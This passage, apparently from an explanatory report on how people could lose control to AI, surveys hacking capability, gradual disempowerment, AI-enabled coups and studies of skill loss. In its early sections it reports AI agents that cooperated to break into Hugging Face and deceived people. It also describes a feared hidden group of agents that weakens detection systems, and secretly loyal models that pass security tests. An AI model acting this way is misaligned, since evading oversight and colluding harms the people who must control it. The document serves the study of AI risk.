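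Downloadable models will also help attackers. AISI found that they trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking. If that gap held, a downloadable model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027, and anyone could run it without OpenAI's monitoring. AISI warns that the gap may be larger for the most recent jumps in ability. Either way, defenders have limited time to use the best models while access is restricted.

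An AI rated Critical would fall short of Bostrom's hacking superpower, because attackers and defenders will have similar tools. It could still do great damage to organisations that have not repaired their systems.

### From entering a network to governing a society

An AI that breaks into a network keeps its access only until someone shuts it out. Hugging Face closed the flaws, cancelled the stolen passwords and rebuilt the affected machines, so the agents lost their access. To keep control of a country's infrastructure, an AI would have to survive that kind of response from thousands of organisations, many of which would be looking for it after the first serious attack.

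To control people, an AI would also have to do more than cause damage. Shutting down a power station can black out a city, but it does not make the police, courts or workers obey. An AI might threaten further blackouts unless people did as it asked, but each threat would give officials more reason to disconnect equipment, operate it by hand and search for the intruder.

The events of 2026 are much better evidence for the early stages of Christiano's scenario, in which agents take over their company and spread beyond it, than for the last stage, in which they overthrow a government.

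Cotra, one of the three investigators of the July attack, is more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she calls the incident "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. She bases this estimate on how many agents cooperated, how ambitious their goals were and how willing they were to deceive, not on how much of the world's infrastructure they controlled. The estimate is a personal judgement and does not mean that a takeover has a 50% chance of happening.

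The next step she fears is a hidden group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company. In August she thought leading models would probably be able to establish such a group within six months. The group could then recruit newer and more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its work to its AI, and governments and armed forces would come to depend on the same systems. In this account, the agents get a foothold by hacking but gain most of their later power because people keep handing over work.

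## How people could lose control without a superintelligence

People could lose control by handing too much work to AI, even if no AI ever hacked a computer or hid what it was doing. A company might automate its customer service to match a rival's lower costs, and a ministry might let software assess benefit claims to clear a backlog. Each decision could be sensible, but together they could cause a passive loss of control.

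A small group could also seize power deliberately, using obedient AI in place of the soldiers and officials it would otherwise need.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the best-known account of how people could lose influence without any sudden takeover. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly serve human interests today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
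2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. AI that replaces human work and thought weakens both kinds of influence.
4. Some of these systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that grows rich through automation can lobby for laws that favour more of it.
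6. If all the systems drift away from human interests together, people end up unable to command resources or influence what happens.

The second step is the most important. Employers pay wages because they need workers, and those wages give people power as consumers. Governments need people to pay taxes, fight wars and run offices, so they have practical reasons to keep the population healthy, educated and reasonably content. Ideas have also needed human minds to spread, so a culture that ruined its members was at a disadvantage. AI can now write, recommend and pass on ideas too.

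Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people lose most of their influence but may live comfortably, perhaps better than they do now. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs because, for example, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. This could lead to human extinction even if no AI has the goal of killing people.

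### The threshold is a cheap enough substitute

An employer can save money by replacing a person with an AI that does the job worse. Suppose a clerk earns $40 an hour and processes ten insurance claims an hour, so each claim costs $4. An AI processes a claim for 10 cents but makes one more mistake than the clerk in every 50 claims, and each mistake costs $100 to fix. The extra mistakes add an average of $2 a claim, which brings the total to $2.10, a little over half of what the clerk costs.

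AI could therefore disempower people while being much less capable at each job than a superintelligence, but it would still need to do a wide range of jobs. Replacing clerks does not disempower humanity if the clerks can find other work that someone needs. Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds only if machines are more competitive than people in almost every role, including physical work and most of the new jobs that automation creates. This range is about as broad as the stricter definitions of AGI require.

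AI was not close to this when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviewed the evidence in February. National studies in Denmark and the United States had found no discernible effect on overall employment. Other research found that employment in the American jobs most exposed to AI had fallen among younger workers but held steady or risen among older ones. Economists disagree about how AI will affect jobs and wages in the future. Earlier waves of automation caused hardship and then often higher wages, but some expect wages and employment to fall significantly if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks.

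### A government that no longer needs wage earners

Losing their work could weaken people's political influence, because governments depend on the taxes workers pay. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on workers' wages and spending. If a quarter of the workers emigrate or stop work in protest, the government loses $20 billion, a fifth of its income.

AI then takes over most of the work and the economy grows. The government now raises $300 billion, with $285 billion from AI companies and $15 billion from workers. The same protest would cost it $3.75 billion, or just over 1% of its income. Everyone can still vote, and the government could easily afford to support the whole population. But it would lose little money by treating people badly and a great deal if the AI companies left.

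Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live mainly off oil or other resources and depend less on taxing their citizens. Norway is one exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969 and has remained one, so good institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, police and army. A state that had automated those jobs as well would depend on its citizens for much less.

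A guaranteed income could prevent absolute disempowerment, but it would not restore this kind of influence. Workers can withhold their labour from an employer who needs it. People living on a government payment have nothing similar to withhold, so they would have to rely on votes, courts and the goodwill of officials to keep the payment.

### What people can no longer do

Most accounts of loss of control start with what an AI can do. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, ask what people can no longer do. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided the goals would not come about anyway. It has four requirements:

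- People must be able to set goals and change them.
- They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which Chin and colleagues call "requisite variety".
- The people and machines they rely on must have goals that fit the overall one.

AI can undermine any of these without gaining control itself. For example, if litigants use AI to flood a court with fake evidence, which takes much less work to make than to check, the judges may become unable to decide cases properly.

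Chin and colleagues apply their definition at three scales. In one of their examples for individuals, a chatbot offered by the US National Eating Disorders Association in 2023 gave harmful advice to people seeking help. Those people still made their own decisions, but with bad information.

One of the examples for organisations is the payments company Klarna. Its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. Klarna cut back on hiring, but service then got worse, especially for unusual problems, and the company had to recruit people again.

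Keeping people in the process does not always prevent mistakes. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea advertised a "tank" tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that an AI tool had reportedly suggested. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed off without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without sending it for approval.

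Humanity has no central authority and no agreed set of goals. Chin and colleagues think it could lose control as many small decisions to delegate to AI, often reasonable ones, add up. Relying on a few suppliers makes this riskier. By late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied an estimated 88% of the models that businesses paid to use in their own software, so thousands of organisations could make the same mistake at once.

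Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control to AI far below superintelligence, and already do. This is true by their definition, which is so broad that it also covers missing a train and losing an election. More usefully, they distinguish failures that people can recover from and failures that spread. Klarna recovered because its managers noticed the problem and there were still people to hire. If every company had automated the same work ten years earlier, few trained people might be left, and Klarna's systems might no longer have a place for them.

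A society in which every AI obeyed its owner but most people had no influence would not count as loss of control under the usual definition. Chin and colleagues would count it, because they always ask who is in control and of what.

### Evidence on over-reliance and loss of skill

People can take work back more easily if they still know how to do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues in which clinicians had become worse at detecting tumours without AI, three months after AI support arrived. The study covered colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish endoscopy centres. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards, a drop of six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate.

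The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. It also did not establish whether the doctors would regain the skill with practice.

Randomised trials give better evidence of cause and effect, though over much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people for three experiments. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with help from GPT-5, which already had the answers, while another group worked alone. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and gave both groups three more problems. The people who had used AI solved 57% of them, and the others solved 74%.

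That gap was probably inflated. The researchers had excluded people who could not solve enough of the early problems, but weak participants could pass this check by asking the AI. In the second experiment they tested everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but that could easily have been chance.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. Those who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. But participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. They also lost no money for wrong answers, so some may simply have stopped trying.

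A larger trial in a school had a similar result. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes how Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those students did 48% better than the others during practice but 17% worse in an exam without AI. Liu and colleagues note that a version of GPT-4 designed to tutor students reduced the harm.

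Over-reliance differs from loss of skill, because a person may know how to spot a mistake and not bother. The data-labelling experiment with 2,784 people measured over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that making people think slowly and deliberately can counteract some of the mental shortcuts behind over-reliance, and that the size of the effect varies with the task and with how accountable people are.

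In some settings the effect is small. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI made doctors' diagnoses more accurate overall. Doctors did worse after seeing the AI's output in only 32 cases (0.6%), and in 12 of those they replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one. This is good evidence that experts do not accept AI's advice blindly. It does not show whether they would keep their skills, since people can do better with AI while getting worse at working alone.

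This evidence falls well short of showing lasting disempowerment. The studies cover minutes or months and measure how well individuals do particular tasks. None of them measures whether people lose political or economic influence, or whether an institution could still replace its AI with people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a lack of long-term evidence makes it hard to distinguish short-term adaptation from lasting change.

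Losing skills could make delegation harder to reverse, but in Kulveit and colleagues' account, people could keep all their skills and still lose influence because nobody would need to pay for those skills.

### AI-enabled coups

Gradual disempowerment might leave nobody in charge. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to rule everyone else.

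Today, even dictators need many people to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners who tried to seize power in the Soviet Union failed within three days, partly because troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. To avoid the risk of such refusals, a small group would need AI and machines to take over several kinds of work.

| People a ruler needs | What they can refuse to do | What AI and machines would have to do |
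|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | attack crowds, arrest opponents, guard buildings | operate weapons and robots, patrol and hold territory |
| Officials | collect taxes, enforce orders, keep records | run government offices and watch for resistance |
| Workers and technicians | supply power, food, weapons and repairs | run and maintain factories, networks and the robots themselves |

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways people could lose control without a superintelligence. First, the head of a government or army could openly replace staff with AI that obeys only that leader. Second, people at an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them. The model might pass security tests and later control military robots. Third, a few people could keep exclusive access to AI that is better than any expert at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

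These routes require different levels of ability. An AI that replaces a soldier has to follow orders competently but doesn't have to be a brilliant strategist. The third route requires an AI with superhuman skill in some fields, but not the breadth that would make it an ASI.

A group might need only a modest number of loyal machines to seize a capital, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stood aside. Ruling the country afterwards would take more, but office work is probably easier to automate than soldiering, so a ruler might be able to replace many officials before replacing soldiers. The East German secret police employed about 90,000 people to watch a population of 16 million. AI that reads messages and transcribes calls could already do a lot of that work, and better surveillance would let a small loyal force control more people.

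For now, the need for soldiers is a strong protection. According to Steckler, most US military equipment is useless without a human crew. This would limit human plotters as much as AI. The protection would weaken if armies bought large numbers of autonomous weapons, particularly if one company supplied the AI for all of them.

Making AI more obedient would not prevent this kind of coup and could make it easier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, let auditors look for secret loyalties, and share access to the most capable systems among several institutions. An AI that can refuse its commander's orders is harder to misuse, but it is also less fully under human control, and someone has to decide which orders it should refuse.

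### Whether people would resist

People could vote for limits on AI, refuse to use it, strike or boycott companies. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios overlook this resistance. He says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest and political conflict, and so describe a society that slides towards disaster with little opposition.

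Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If customers believe a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of losing work or influence could similarly start a movement against AI long before AI replaces most workers. Chin and colleagues give the ozone layer as an example of people acting together on a global threat. It began to recover after countries banned the chemicals that were destroying it.

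Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that people would notice the process and stop it. They answer that the systems people would use to resist are under the same pressure. Voters might ask the government to protect jobs, but companies that profit from automation could use their money to influence the government and public opinion. A country that restricted AI might fall behind its rivals, and a company that kept its human staff might lose to one that didn't. AI could also give governments more influence over what people believe, which would make it harder for people to organise.

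Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' political attitudes to the right, and the change lasted after they switched back. This shows that automated ranking can influence opinion, but not that it could stop people from defending their own livelihoods.

Jedlička's objection is strongest while most people still do work that others need, because a strike or a lost election can then do real damage. Kulveit and colleagues' answer becomes stronger as that work disappears. Much therefore depends on whether people act early, and a gradual process gives them time but no obvious moment to begin. The ozone precedent is only partly encouraging, because countries sacrificed far less by giving up a few chemicals than they might by giving up an advantage in AI.

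Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence and strengthening human institutions, but they acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Jedlička does not claim that resistance would succeed or stay peaceful. He thinks the worst disruption might come from conflict over AI that people expect but nobody has built yet. A government that feared such unrest would have a reason to automate its police and army sooner, which would make it less dependent on people who could refuse its orders.
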